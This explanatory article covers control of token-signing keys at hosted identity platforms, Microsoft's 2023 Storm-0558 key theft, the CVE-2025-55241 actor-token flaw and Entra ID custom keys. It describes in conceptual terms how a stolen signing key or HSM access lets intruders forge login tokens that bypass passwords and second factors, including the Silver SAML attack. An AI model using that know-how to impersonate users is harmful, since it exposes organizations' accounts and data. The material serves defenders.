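# Who holds the keys that sign login tokens: hosted identity platforms and their customers

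## How signed login tokens work and what holding the key means

Single sign-on lets a person log in once and then use many applications. An identity provider checks who the user is and issues a token, a short-lived, signed message confirming the user's identity. Tokens can also be about programs. Applications that accept the token instead of checking the user themselves, such as a payroll system or a mail server, are called relying parties. Many organizations rent their identity provider from Microsoft (Entra ID), Okta or Google. Each customer gets a tenant, its own separate area within a platform that the provider runs for all its customers.

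A provider signs tokens with a private signing key. Relying parties check the signature with the matching public verification key, which cannot create signatures. Anyone who can use the signing key can create a token for any user the key covers. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a draft guide from the US standards agency NIST, describes two campaigns in which intruders used forged tokens to read government email. NIST published the final version on 15 September 2026 (NIST, 2026).

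Control of a key can mean being able to make it, keep it or use it. These abilities are separate, and more than one party can have each of them. How much control a customer can have over a key that its provider uses all day depends on which ability is meant.

### One login, step by step

Say that Ana, who works in an accounts department, opens her employer's payroll application on a Tuesday morning. Systems differ in the details, but her login follows the typical flow that Galluzzo and Regenscheid set out:

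1. Ana's browser asks the payroll application for a page.
2. The application finds no open session for her and redirects the browser to the identity provider. The redirect carries the application's identifier and usually a random value, the nonce.
3. The provider looks up the login rules for payroll and asks Ana for a password and a one-time code from her phone.
4. Ana supplies both. The provider writes a token, signs it and hands it to her browser.
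5. The browser passes the token to the payroll application, which checks it.
6. The application opens a session and shows Ana her page.

In step 5 the application decides whether to accept the token. It has never seen Ana's password or her code, and it does not ask the provider about her. It needs only the provider's key set, the published list of verification keys that relying parties use to decide which signatures to accept. The provider puts this list at a web address, and applications usually keep a copy rather than download it at every login. In its documentation on access tokens, Microsoft calls 24 hours a reasonable interval for checking whether the keys have changed.

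### Inside the token

The token in Ana's browser is a JSON Web Token, or JWT. Here is an invented one, decoded and spread over several lines:

```
HEADER
{ "alg": "RS256",
  "kid": "key-2026-11" }

CLAIMS
{ "iss": "https://login.idp.example",
  "sub": "user-48213",
  "aud": "payroll-app",
  "iat": 1796115600,
  "exp": 1796119200,
  "nonce": "t7Rk2x",
  "amr": ["pwd", "otp"] }

SIGNATURE
Vb3kQ9...(several hundred characters)
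```

The header identifies the signing algorithm and, under "kid", the key. The claims give the issuer, the user (Ana is number 48213), the audience and two times. The times are in seconds since the start of 1970 and correspond to 09:00 and 10:00 UTC on 1 December 2026. The last claim, "amr", lists the login methods Ana used: a password and a one-time code. In transit, the three parts are encoded as strings of characters separated by dots. Anyone who obtains the token can decode and read the claims unless the provider has also encrypted it.

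RS256 is a form of RSA signature. The provider computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the header and claims and pads it into a large number *m*. It then calculates

s = m^d mod n

where *d* is the secret part of the signing key and *s* is the signature. The key set contains *n* and a second number, *e*. The payroll application calculates s^e mod n, which gives back *m*, and compares the result with its own hash of the header and claims. If someone has altered a single character, the two do not match. Getting from *n* and *e* to *d* means factoring *n*, which a large quantum computer could do. Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2026), in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, set out NIST's plan for replacing algorithms with this weakness.

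*OpenID Connect Core 1.0 incorporating errata set 2* (Sakimura, Bradley and colleagues, 2023), the specification behind tokens like Ana's, requires the application to check more than the signature. The application must confirm that the issuer exactly matches the one it expects. It must also find its own identifier in the audience claim, since otherwise a token for the canteen's booking page would also give access to payroll. It must reject the token after the expiry time, with an allowance of a few minutes for differences between clocks. If it sent a nonce in step 2, it must check that the token contains the same nonce.

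### Why the key makes passwords and second factors irrelevant

An intruder with the signing key can open the payroll page, receive a nonce like any other visitor, and write and sign a token containing Ana's user number, the current time and that nonce. The issuer and audience are correct, the token has not expired, and the signature matches a key in the key set, so payroll opens a session as Ana.

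Steps 3 and 4 never took place, but payroll's only evidence of them is the "amr" claim, where the intruder typed "otp". The intruder can still do this if Ana changes her password or replaces her phone. To impersonate the finance director instead, the intruder changes the user number.

Short token lifetimes do not help much either. They limit the damage from a stolen token (Microsoft by default gives most access tokens a random lifetime of between 60 and 90 minutes), but someone with the key can sign another. The provider's sign-in log will not record the forged token, because the provider did not issue it. In an interview for Fierce Network's *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era*, Galluzzo stressed that a compromised signing key makes attacks much harder to detect, as well as harder to deal with.

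A signing key works only at relying parties that accept it, which may mean one customer's applications or those of every tenant on the platform. Its usefulness to an intruder also depends on how tokens are delivered. In OpenID Connect's authorization code flow, the browser carries only a temporary code, which the application exchanges for the token over a direct, encrypted connection to the provider. Sakimura and colleagues let the application skip the signature check in this case, because the connection already proves where the token came from. An intruder who has the signing key but no access to the provider's servers has no valid code to offer, and so cannot get the application to accept a forged token. Galluzzo and Regenscheid therefore recommend direct delivery over delivery through the browser for high-risk uses. But application programming interfaces (APIs), through which programs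 communicate, commonly take tokens straight from the caller, and a forged token works there.

### SAML, OpenID Connect and OAuth

Discussions of these platforms usually involve three standards, OAuth, OpenID Connect and SAML. OAuth lets a program obtain an access token and use it to call an API, on a user's behalf or on its own. A nightly backup job, for example, can log in this way with no human present. OAuth alone gives the application no information about how a user logged in. OpenID Connect adds that information in an ID token, the kind Ana's browser carried. SAML is older, and its tokens are XML documents called assertions. Its key set is part of a metadata file, usually in the form of a certificate. SAML suits web applications but works poorly with mobile apps and APIs. Forging tokens with a signing key works on the same principle in all three standards.

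Some systems use a shared secret instead of a key pair. The relying party checks the token with the same secret that created it, so any party that can check a token can also forge one. Galluzzo and Regenscheid generally advise against this, but acknowledge that if each pair of systems has its own secret, losing one exposes only that pair. The final NIST guide focuses on key pairs, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery*. The platforms discussed here do too.

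### Five powers over a key

"Who holds the key?" sounds like a question with one answer. It is more useful to ask who has each of five powers.

The first power is generating the key. Whoever creates it outside protected hardware can keep a copy. The second is storing it. A busy provider may need the same key on several machines, plus backups, and any copy could be stolen. The third is using the key to sign, which does not require possession. A program with permission to send signing requests can get tokens signed even if it can never read the key.

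The operator withdraws a signing key by removing its verification key from the key set. Relying parties stop accepting the key's signatures only when they next fetch the set, so an application that refreshes its copy once a day can keep accepting signatures from a stolen key for most of a day. Many SAML applications rely on a certificate that an administrator uploaded by hand, so someone has to replace it in each application. The draft by Galluzzo and Regenscheid also requires the operator to destroy every remaining copy of the private key, including backups.

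The fifth power, deciding which verification keys relying parties accept, can override the other four. If a customer generates a key in its own data centre and never lets the provider copy it, but the provider still publishes the key set, then the provider, or an intruder with the provider's access, can create a second key pair and add its verification key to the set. Payroll will accept whatever the new key signs, even though the customer's own key is still safe. Whoever administers the application also holds part of this power, because that person chooses which identity provider and key set the application trusts.

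The table shows how four arrangements divide these powers. With bring your own key (BYOK), the customer supplies a key that the provider stores and uses. A customer-held key stays in a system the customer runs or controls, so the provider cannot copy it. Not every platform offers every arrangement.

| Arrangement | Generates | Stores | Can sign | Can withdraw | Decides which keys count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
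| Provider-generated key | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider, sometimes at the customer's request | Provider |
| BYOK | Customer | Provider, plus any copy the customer keeps | Provider, and the customer if it kept a copy | Provider, usually on the customer's instruction | Provider |
| Customer-held key that the provider may call | Customer | Customer | Customer, and the provider while the customer allows it | Customer can stop new signatures; the key set's publisher ends acceptance | Whoever publishes the key set, often the provider |
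| Self-hosted server | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer |

The first row shows the usual arrangement. According to Pogorelec's summary of the final NIST guide, cloud providers protect the signing keys and issue the tokens, while customers configure the service and manage who may access what. With BYOK (bring your own key), the customer knows where the key came from and may be able to replace it on its own schedule, but the provider can still sign tokens for any user, and there may now be a second copy of the key that could leak.

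Self-hosting gives the customer all five powers and the work that comes with them. *NIST IR 8587 (Initial Public Draft) analysis* (Łaskawiec, 2026) compares the NIST draft with Keycloak, an open-source identity server that organizations can run themselves. The draft recommends replacing signing keys automatically, a feature that was still a request in Keycloak's backlog in January 2026.

### What a hardware security module prevents

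A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-evident device that holds a key and signs data without letting the key be copied out. The identity server sends it the data to sign, often just a hash of that data, and receives a signature. An intruder who steals the server's disks or reads its memory does not get the key.

Galluzzo and Regenscheid name two threats to signing keys: someone may steal the key or gain use of the signing function. A hardware security module (HSM) addresses the first threat but can do little about the second, because the hash it is given to sign doesn't show whether the user logged in. The HSM signs for any caller with the right credentials, including the identity server's software and its administrators. An intruder who takes over the software or an administrator's account can therefore get an invented token signed.

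An intruder who can sign only through the HSM is still much less dangerous than a thief who has copied the key. The thief can sign tokens on any computer, where the operator can't see it happen. The intruder has to keep access to the HSM, and each request may leave a log entry, so the operator could compare the number of signatures with the number of logins.

Removing the intruder's access may not end the attack. During one afternoon of access, the intruder could have the HSM sign an access token that expires in ten years. A careful relying party would reject such a long lifetime, but the intruder could instead prepare a few thousand ordinary-looking tokens, each becoming valid an hour after the previous one, and use each when its time came. A nonce would prevent this because nobody can predict it, but access tokens for APIs usually don't have one. The reliable remedy is to withdraw the key,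 even though no one copied it.

The same reasoning applies when the customer holds the key but lets the provider request signatures made with it. The customer can log the requests and shut off signing, but it cannot block individual forgeries unless it checks each request against evidence of the login that the provider could not have made up.

### Encryption keys are a different thing

Cloud companies also let customers control encryption keys. The term "customer-managed key" usually refers to an encryption root key, which protects other stored keys and data, rather than a key that signs login tokens. In a common design, the provider encrypts each database with a separate data key, then encrypts the data keys with the root key. If the customer disables the root key, the stored data becomes unreadable, even to the provider.

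Payroll checks Ana's token with a verification key, and the root key can neither produce nor check the signature. Encryption at rest does not stop a forger, because once payroll accepts a forged token in Ana's name, it decrypts her records and displays them as it would for Ana.

A provider has to store its signing key, and it can encrypt that key with another one. The draft by Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommends encrypting backup copies of private keys with a further key in a hardware module. If a customer controlled the key that encrypted the provider's working copy, the customer could refuse to unlock the signing key the next time the provider's servers needed to load it. Until then, the provider could still sign any token, and a copy that someone had taken after decryption would keep working until the verification key was removed from the key set.

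## The 2023 theft of a Microsoft signing key

In May and June 2023, intruders read email at 22 organizations using login tokens they had signed with a key stolen from Microsoft. They also accessed 503 personal accounts linked to those organizations. The fullest public report on the intrusion is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a US panel of officials and private experts, questioned Microsoft, its competitors, victims and government investigators.

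The intruders took about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. Several of the mailboxes there belonged to people who were preparing Secretary of State Antony Blinken's visit to Beijing. The intruders also read the mail of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and of Nicholas Burns, the ambassador to China. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558, and the Board describes it as affiliated with the Chinese government.

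### How a customer noticed

The State Department's security team, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. On 15 June 2023 the team saw odd patterns of access to the department's mail, and the next day a rule it had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", produced several alerts. The rule compared the applications opening each mailbox with the ones that normally opened it. It had raised false alarms before, and this activity could have been normal too, but the team investigated and called Microsoft.

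The rule depended on a log called MailItemsAccessed, which Microsoft then supplied only with a more expensive licence. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, few if any other victims had bought that licence. The Commerce Department had not, and it learned from Microsoft that it had been breached a week after State's discovery. Microsoft could then turn the log on for Commerce, but it had not collected the earlier entries. Microsoft first dated the access to Commerce's data to 21 June, but other audit logs later showed that the date was 6 June.

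Microsoft at first assumed that malware on customers' devices was stealing genuine tokens (Microsoft, 2023), and investigators pursued this mistaken theory for ten days. On Microsoft's early advice, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days collecting as many of the victims' devices as it could. Investigators changed course after finding that the intruders' sessions in the mail system did not match any token in Microsoft's logs of tokens issued. On 26 June Microsoft identified the signing key the intruders had used.

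The intruders were using a key for consumer accounts to sign tokens for business accounts. No Microsoft system does this, so Microsoft could find the forged requests by searching for that combination. If the intruders had stolen a business signing key, there would have been no such mismatch, and investigators would have had to compare each token with the record of tokens issued.

### An old key that still worked

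Microsoft created the stolen key in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer services such as Outlook.com. Its identity system for businesses replaced keys automatically, but staff replaced keys in the separate consumer system by hand, and infrequently. In 2021, after this manual process contributed to a major cloud outage, Microsoft stopped replacing consumer keys altogether. It had planned to retire the 2016 key that March but postponed doing so. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that nothing alerted the responsible teams to the age of keys still in use.

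Microsoft described the key as "inactive" but also counted it among the consumer keys that were valid at the time of the intrusion. Both descriptions can be true, because a provider can stop signing with a key long before relying parties stop accepting it. Until they do, a thief can use the key to forge tokens that they will accept.

The intruders' consumer key should have worked only for consumer accounts. It also gave them access to business mail because of a separate mistake, which Microsoft explained in *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023). In September 2018, the company began publishing its consumer and business verification keys at one common address because customers wanted applications that could accept both kinds of account. This is safe if each application also checks which accounts a key is valid for. Microsoft described that check in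 its documentation but did not build it into the software library that developers used to verify signatures. When the mail systems switched to the common address in 2022, their developers assumed that the library did all the checks, so they did not add this one.

The mail system therefore accepted a token for a State Department mailbox that was signed with the consumer key. The signature was mathematically correct and the key was on the list, but the system did not check that the key belonged to the issuer responsible for State's accounts.

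The stolen key gave the intruders access to consumer accounts, and the missing check extended that access to essentially every Exchange Online mailbox in the world. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that without the checking error no business or government customer would have been affected. If the thieves took the key in 2021, as Microsoft suspects, it could not open business mail until a year later, when a different team changed the mail systems.

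A second flaw, in Outlook's web service, let the intruders obtain new access tokens by presenting ones they already had. Microsoft fixed the flaw on 26 June, blocked the stolen key in business webmail on 27 June, finished replacing the key on 29 June and blocked it for the affected consumer accounts on 3 July. Microsoft's dates are easier to believe than the Board's, because the Board has Microsoft invalidating the key on 24 June, two days before discovering which key was involved.

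The intruders could have used the key against more victims than they did. Microsoft told the Cyber Safety Review Board that it was confident they had used the key only against Exchange Online, and that they seemed to have limited their targets to reduce the chance of detection. They could also have entered other applications, including some from outside companies, that accepted consumer accounts or checked tokens carelessly.

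### What nobody established about the theft

Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about how the attackers obtained the key, ranging from an insider copying it when it was created to an adversary breaking the cryptography with a quantum computer. Nine months after the discovery, the company still did not know how or when the theft had happened.

In September 2023 Microsoft announced that its technical investigation had concluded and gave the following explanation, which the public believed for a time. In April 2021 a consumer signing system crashed and saved a snapshot of its memory, a "crash dump", which by mistake contained the key. Staff moved the snapshot from the isolated production network to a debugging environment on the ordinary corporate network. Storm-0558 later took over the account of an engineer who had access to that environment. Microsoft had not kept its logs long enough to confirm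 that the intruders copied the file, but it called this the most probable way they had obtained the key.

On 12 March 2024 Microsoft added a correction to the same page, saying it had never found a crash dump containing the key. It had told the Cyber Safety Review Board in November 2023 that it realized soon after publication that the account was inaccurate, but it corrected the page only after the Board had repeatedly asked when it would. Microsoft's leading hypothesis is still that a staff mistake let key material out of the signing environment and that the intruders reached it through an engineer's account.

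There is good evidence for the 2021 intrusion. The engineer came from Affirmed Networks, which Microsoft bought in 2020, and Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 had compromised the engineer's device before the purchase. Microsoft then gave the engineer corporate credentials, which the intruders used between April and August 2021 to enter the corporate network and look for documents on identity systems. But Microsoft has no direct evidence that they found the key there. It connects this intrusion to the one in 2023 largely because it knows of no other time that the group got into its network.

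If Microsoft cannot explain how the key was stolen, it cannot show customers that the same method would no longer work. The Board also considered it an open question whether the intruders had taken other keys.

### What a separate key for each customer would have changed

The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud companies tie keys to individual customers, so that the theft of one key exposes only one customer. It noted that each customer of Oracle's cloud service already has its own key pair for signing requests. The Board believed each practice on its list would have helped prevent, limit or detect the 2023 intrusion.

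A separate signing key protects a customer only if the relying party rejects every other key for that customer's accounts. The intruders had a consumer key, and Microsoft's mail system accepted consumer keys for business accounts. They would therefore have read the State Department's mail even if Microsoft had signed State's tokens with a key it used only for State. The result would have been the same if State had uploaded its own key to Microsoft, or had kept the key in its own building and never let Microsoft copy it.

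The table compares changes that Microsoft could have made before May 2023, assuming that the intruders had only the 2016 key.

| Change | Personal accounts | Business mail |
|---|---|---|
| Retire the 2016 key on schedule | Safe | Safe |
| Reject consumer keys for business accounts | Exposed | Safe |
| Give each business its own key, but leave the faulty check | Exposed | Exposed |
| Give each business its own key and reject all others for its accounts | Exposed | Safe |
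| Accept only tokens that appear in a record of tokens issued | Safe | Safe |

The Board's findings support the entries for retiring the key, rejecting consumer keys and recording tokens. The entries for separate keys are inferences from Microsoft's description of the faulty check. Separate keys might have led the mail developers to notice the missing check, by forcing them to look up the right key for each customer, but the benefit would still have come from the check.

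Separate keys would matter much more if someone stole a business signing key. If many customers share that key, the thief can impersonate users at all of them, even when every relying party performs every check correctly. Separate keys would limit the thief to one customer, as long as those checks are done correctly. The provider would also have to store the keys separately, because an intruder who got into a shared store might steal thousands of them.

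A provider that keeps a record of the tokens it issues can detect a forged one whichever key the thief has. Google told the Cyber Safety Review Board that it relies on such records as much as possible. It gives each credential a unique identifier when issuing it and later looks that identifier up in a database, where a forged token has no entry. The Board noted that this method does not extend to outside applications that accept a provider's tokens. Payroll software from another company, for example, would still depend on the signature.

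### Microsoft's repairs

Microsoft made some repairs within weeks. In the summer of 2023 it revoked all the consumer signing keys that had been valid during the intrusion, issued new ones, and kept them in the better protected store it already used for business keys. It also corrected its software libraries to check automatically which accounts a key may sign for. In November 2023 it announced the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme whose progress reports are the main source for what followed.

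By September 2024, according to Microsoft's *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024), Entra ID and the consumer service generated, stored and automatically replaced their access token signing keys in HSMs, in both Microsoft's public cloud and its US government cloud. Automatic replacement removed the manual procedure that had led Microsoft to stop replacing keys in 2021. The company also began keeping security logs for two years, including all security events during the life of each current signing key. With such logs from 2021, it might have been able to determine whether the stolen key was taken from a crash dump.

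Microsoft's next step was to move its signing services to confidential virtual machines. The processor encrypts the memory of these machines so that the underlying computer's software and administrators cannot read it. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reported that by April 2025 the company had moved the consumer service and was moving Entra ID's. By the November 2025 report, it had moved about 95% of Entra ID's signing machines.

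Moving these machines would help even if the HSMs worked perfectly, because an HSM signs for whoever controls the signing software. It would help more if the servers load keys into memory to sign quickly. Microsoft describes generating, storing and replacing keys in HSMs, but it is unclear whether the HSMs also make every signature. The Cyber Safety Review Board accepted that conventional HSMs may not cope with the largest workloads. If the remaining 5% of machines use the same keys as the rest, they matter more than their small share suggests, because a thief needs only one copy of a key.

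Microsoft also worked on the checking error. In September 2024 its standard libraries checked 73% of the tokens that Entra ID issued for Microsoft's own applications, rising to 90% in April 2025 and more than 94% in the November report. Other code checks the rest, and the 2023 failure shows how much can depend on one team's assumptions about such code. Microsoft had also begun including proprietary data in genuine tokens to help detect forgeries, though only a few services used this check in September 2024. A token without the data is suspect, but an intruder who studies enough real tokens may learn to copy the data, so its presence is only weak evidence that a token is genuine.

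Microsoft has given much less detail about separating keys. One of the programme's objectives is to divide signing keys more finely so that a stolen key does less damage. Microsoft lists this on its progress page as implemented for "many key types", but gives no figure and does not say whether any of these keys covers just one customer.

According to the summary of Microsoft's most recent progress report, *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), three of the programme's objectives had reached their target, three were close and twelve had made significant progress. The accompanying post, *Securing our future* (2026), reports 98.7% isolation of credentials that could let an intruder cross from one environment to another. It also states a goal of moving critical products to quantum-resistant cryptography by 2029. Neither page updates the 95% figure for signing machines.

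### The case for leaving keys with the provider

Few customers could do this work themselves. Microsoft put the programme's effort at the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers in 2024 and 35,000 in November 2025 (*Securing our future*, 2025). Only a fraction of them can have worked on signing keys, but most organizations don't have even a small specialist team that automates key replacement and watches for forgeries all day. Customers who run their own servers lose keys too, as the SolarWinds attacks showed.

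A provider can also repair everyone's systems at once. Microsoft took a week from identifying the stolen key to blocking it everywhere it had been used, and customers did not have to do anything. Microsoft could search for forged tokens across all its customers, and the Cyber Safety Review Board found that only Microsoft could identify most of the victims. If each of the 22 organizations had run its own identity server, each would have had to detect its own intrusion, and only the State Department had shown that it could.

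The same scale makes mistakes more harmful, and can make a provider reluctant to do routine maintenance. If a company replaces the signing key on its own server and something goes wrong, its staff cannot log in for a morning. When a replacement went wrong at Microsoft, it contributed to a major cloud outage, and the company responded by leaving old keys in place. Automatic replacement should make providers less likely to do that.

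Microsoft's size did not guarantee good security practice either. The Board judged the company's security culture inadequate and found that other large cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked. The case for letting a provider hold the signing keys therefore depends on the provider, and customers choosing one need a way to judge how well it protects those keys.

Outsiders can check some of Microsoft's claims but not the most important ones. Anyone can download the published key set regularly and see when verification keys are added or removed. Someone who had kept copies for several years could have noticed that the 2016 key was overdue for retirement. But a verification key looks the same whether its private partner is in an HSM or in a file on an engineer's laptop. The public must trust Microsoft about the use of HSMs, the share of signing machines moved and the number of engineers.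 Microsoft publishes the firmware of Azure Integrated HSM, a newer security chip, but inspecting that code would not show whether Entra ID signs tokens with the chip.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's inquiry shows that an outside check can work. Microsoft had found no crash dump containing the key, but it admitted this publicly only after the Board pressed it for a correction. To make such checks regular, the Board recommended that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, confirm each year which of the listed practices the major providers follow. CISA would publish the results and name any company that refused to answer.

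### A flaw that needed no stolen key

Independent researchers can also test how a provider's systems check tokens. In July 2025, while preparing conference talks, the Dutch security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a flaw that would have let him take control of almost any organization's Entra ID tenant. *One Token to rule them all* (Mollema, 2025), published that September, describes the flaw, which is now numbered CVE-2025-55241.

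The flaw involved undocumented "actor tokens", which Microsoft's services used to act on behalf of users when calling one another. The Azure AD Graph API, an old programming interface for managing Entra ID, did not check these tokens properly. With a token requested in his own test tenant, Mollema could act as any user in any other tenant, including its most powerful administrators. Tenants in Microsoft's separate national clouds were probably the only exceptions.

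He did not need a signing key, because Microsoft's own service supplied the token he started from. HSMs, confidential virtual machines and frequent key replacement would therefore not have stopped him. As in 2023, a system accepted a token without properly checking which users it could represent. Practical 365's *Death by Token* points out that the flaw had gone unnoticed throughout the Secure Future Initiative, which by then had been running for more than a year and a half.

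Customers had no defence either. Actor tokens were exempt from Conditional Access, the rules a customer can set to require, for example, a second factor or a company laptop, and Mollema found no other setting that would have protected a tenant. Holding its own signing key would not have helped a customer, because the old interface accepted Microsoft's internal tokens regardless of how the customer's users logged in. Customers also could not have relied on spotting the intruder, as State did. According to NHIMG, a group that follows the security of credentials used by software, Microsoft logged neither the issue nor the use of actor tokens, and nobody could revoke one during its 24-hour life.

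Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on 17 July, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Microsoft Entra ID Vulnerability*. The fix protected every tenant at once, but most tenants' administrators first heard of the flaw two months later.

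## Microsoft Entra ID: the shared key and the key a customer can upload

By default, Entra ID signs the tokens for a customer's applications with a key that it also uses for other customers. Microsoft's *Customize claims issued in the JSON web token (JWT) for enterprise applications* calls it the "Azure global sign-in key". For each application, a customer can use its own key instead, but has to give Microsoft a copy. The choices differ somewhat for SAML applications and for Azure AD B2C, an older product that handles logins for a company's own customers.

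### The global key

The global key is actually several key pairs, any of which Entra ID may use to sign a token. Microsoft says it always publishes more than one verification key. It replaces the keys periodically, without a fixed schedule, and can replace them immediately in an emergency. An application that receives a token signed with an unfamiliar key should download the key set again right away, but no more than once every five minutes.

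Each entry in the key set names the issuer that the key may sign for. Shortened, and with invented key names, two entries look like this:

```
{ "kid": "key-A", "issuer": ".../{tenantid}/v2.0" }
{ "kid": "key-B", "issuer": ".../9188040d-.../v2.0" }
```

The braces in the first entry mark a placeholder. When the payroll application checks Ana's token, it takes the tenant number from the token, puts it in the placeholder and compares the result with the token's issuer. Key A therefore works for any tenant. Key B contains the fixed number for personal Microsoft accounts, so it should work only for those accounts. Microsoft's mail system lacked this check in 2023.

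Someone who stole key A could sign tokens that pass the check for every tenant. An application can get the keys it uses for this check from an address that contains its tenant's ID, but Microsoft doesn't describe the keys at that address as belonging to the tenant.

A customer's administrator can choose which of Microsoft's published keys signs a particular application's tokens. Microsoft provides this option for testing whether an application can handle a key change, and for old applications that someone has to update by hand. The customer still has no control over the keys themselves, because Microsoft made them all and can sign with any of them.

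### Why Microsoft accepts a customer's key

Microsoft created the custom signing key so customers could change the claims in their tokens. For example, a payroll application might identify people by employee number, which Entra ID does not normally put in a token. An administrator can write a rule that adds it.

The same kind of rule can put false information in a token. An administrator could have Entra ID write the finance director's email address into the token of an ordinary user. Microsoft's signature would be valid, and an application that identified people by email address would let the user in as the finance director. The danger is greater if many companies use the same application, because an administrator at one company could write a rule that lets someone sign in as a user at another.

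Entra ID therefore does not customize an application's claims in this way until the application is explicitly configured to accept the risk. One way to do this is to give the application a separate signing key. An application that reads the ordinary key set will reject a token signed with that key, so its developer has to change it deliberately.

For an application that serves only one tenant, the developer can use a simpler method and turn on a setting called acceptMappedClaims, which lets Entra ID issue customized tokens without a custom key. Microsoft warns against using the setting for applications that serve several tenants. Customers can thus get the same result without their own key, which suggests that Microsoft never meant the custom key feature to give them custody.

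Microsoft's *Claims customization using a policy* lists some SAML claims, including the user's role, that an administrator can change only with a custom key. With such a key, the administrator can also override the audience. Even then, the administrator cannot change many claims in JSON Web Tokens, including the user's identifier and "amr", which records how the user logged in. But these limits apply only to tokens that Entra ID writes, not to ones that someone forges with a copy of the private key.

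### Uploading the key

To give payroll its own key, the customer does the following:

1. An administrator creates a key pair and a certificate. For testing, the certificate can be self-signed, meaning that no outside authority vouches for it.
2. The administrator exports the certificate and private key to a password-protected file. Entra ID accepts only one file format for this, PKCS#12.
3. The administrator sends the file and its password to Microsoft Graph, the programming interface for managing Entra ID. The request attaches them to payroll's service principal, the record that represents the application in the tenant.
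4. Payroll's developer adds "appid=" and the application's identifier to the address where payroll looks up Entra ID's metadata. The metadata then directs payroll to a separate key set for that application.

In outline, the upload in step 3 contains:

```
keyCredentials
  usage: Sign     key: (the private key file, as text)
  usage: Verify   key: (the certificate, as text)
passwordCredentials
  secretText: (the password for the private key file)
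```

The password protects the file while it is on the administrator's computer. It does not protect the file from Microsoft, which receives the file and the password in the same request.

Microsoft's sample script for these steps does little to protect the key. It creates the key in the administrator's own certificate store, exports it to a folder called "temp" and leaves both copies in place. It then prints the whole upload on the screen, including the private key file and its password. An administrator who runs the script on an ordinary laptop should assume the laptop now holds a key that could be used to impersonate anyone to payroll.

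The instructions are also inconsistent, because the written example changes the service principal while the script changes the application's registration, which is a different record. *Not able to set an application specific signing key* (Kalisto, 2024), a developer's question from October 2024, describes uploading a certificate to the service principal and still getting an error that the application had no valid key of its own. Entra ID gives the same error when a key has expired, so a customer that forgets to replace its certificate can lock its users out.

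### What the customer gains

The customer fully gains only the first of the five powers over a key, which is generating it. Even this power is limited, because the customer must be able to export the key and so can't use an HSM that never releases its keys.

As with any bring-your-own-key arrangement, Microsoft stores the customer's key and can sign with it. Anyone who finds a copy the customer kept can also sign with it. Microsoft keeps its own signing keys in hardware security modules, but doesn't say in its upload instructions whether it protects customers' keys the same way.

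The customer can upload a replacement key, which gives it part of the power to withdraw the old one. But Microsoft publishes the application's key set and doesn't say in its instructions how soon the old verification key disappears from that set. Microsoft could also add another key to the set.

If the customer's developers control payroll's code, they can take the fifth power (deciding which keys count) by hard-coding the expected verification key and ignoring the published set of keys. Microsoft calls applications that need manual key updates "inherently less secure and less reliable", mainly because Microsoft may replace its keys without warning. That objection is weaker when the customer chooses the replacement date, but Microsoft would still have a private key that payroll accepts.

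The main benefit of a custom key is that someone who steals the global key cannot use it to log in to payroll, if payroll accepts only its own key. This requires that payroll's key set contain none of the global keys. Microsoft doesn't say whether it contains any, but a customer can check by downloading both sets and comparing them.

### Tokens for Microsoft's own services

A custom key protects an application that the customer registers and whose token checks the customer can change. But Microsoft runs many of an organization's most valuable systems. Azure Resource Manager creates and deletes cloud servers, Azure Storage holds files, Key Vault holds passwords and keys, and Microsoft Graph gives access to mail and the user directory. Microsoft runs both these services and Entra ID, which issues the tokens they accept, so a customer cannot make Storage, for example, read a different key set.

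In its documentation on access tokens, Microsoft mentions the custom signing key only in connection with customized claims. The documentation covers APIs that customers register, and Microsoft expressly excludes its own. Microsoft also says that outsiders cannot check tokens for Microsoft Graph by the usual rules, because those tokens have a proprietary format.

On several points the documentation is silent:

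- It does not say which of Microsoft's keys sign tokens for Storage, Key Vault or Resource Manager, or whether payroll's default tokens share those keys.
- It does not say what would happen if an administrator uploaded a signing key to the record that represents Storage in the tenant.
- It never says outright that customers cannot supply a key for these services, but it gives no way of doing so.

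The safe assumption is that Microsoft's own keys sign all of these tokens.

If the payroll application keeps its records in Azure Storage, a thief who can sign tokens for Storage doesn't need to log in to payroll to steal them. The thief can send Storage a token in the name of payroll's service account and download the files, unless another control blocks the request, such as a rule that limits access to the company's network. If the customer keeps its copy of payroll's signing key in Key Vault, the thief could also get that key by forging a token for an account allowed to read it.

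### A certificate for each SAML application

For SAML applications, by contrast, an administrator sets a separate signing certificate for each application in Entra ID, then configures the application to trust it. According to Semperis' *Meet Silver SAML*, 63% of the applications in Microsoft's catalogue for Entra ID rely on SAML.

The administrator can let Entra ID create the certificate or import one made elsewhere. If Entra ID creates it, nobody can export the private key, so only Microsoft holds the customer's key for that application. The application's administrator decides whether to accept that key. If the administrator installed the certificate by hand, Microsoft cannot add a second one. The customer therefore gets separation and much of the fifth power without handling a private key.

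Importing a certificate adds a risk, because anyone who obtains its private key can sign a SAML response as any user and send it to the application. Semperis, a company that sells protection for directory systems, calls this attack "Silver SAML", and its researchers Tomer Nahum and Eric Woodruff published a tool that carries it out. The forged response gives the attacker access to applications that trust the certificate, such as a company's Salesforce account, but does not log the attacker in to Entra ID itself.

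Semperis found that companies often handle these keys badly. Staff create them on their own computers or on web servers and leave them where an intruder can export them. Some send the key file and its password to colleagues over Teams or Slack.

Companies often import certificates because their security policy requires a recognized authority to issue every certificate. This rule makes sense for public websites, where a browser uses the authority's signature to decide whether to trust a site it has never visited. But most SAML applications ignore the authority and check the login token's signature against the certificate an administrator installed. Other companies import certificates to get a longer lifetime, although Entra ID can issue long-lived ones itself.

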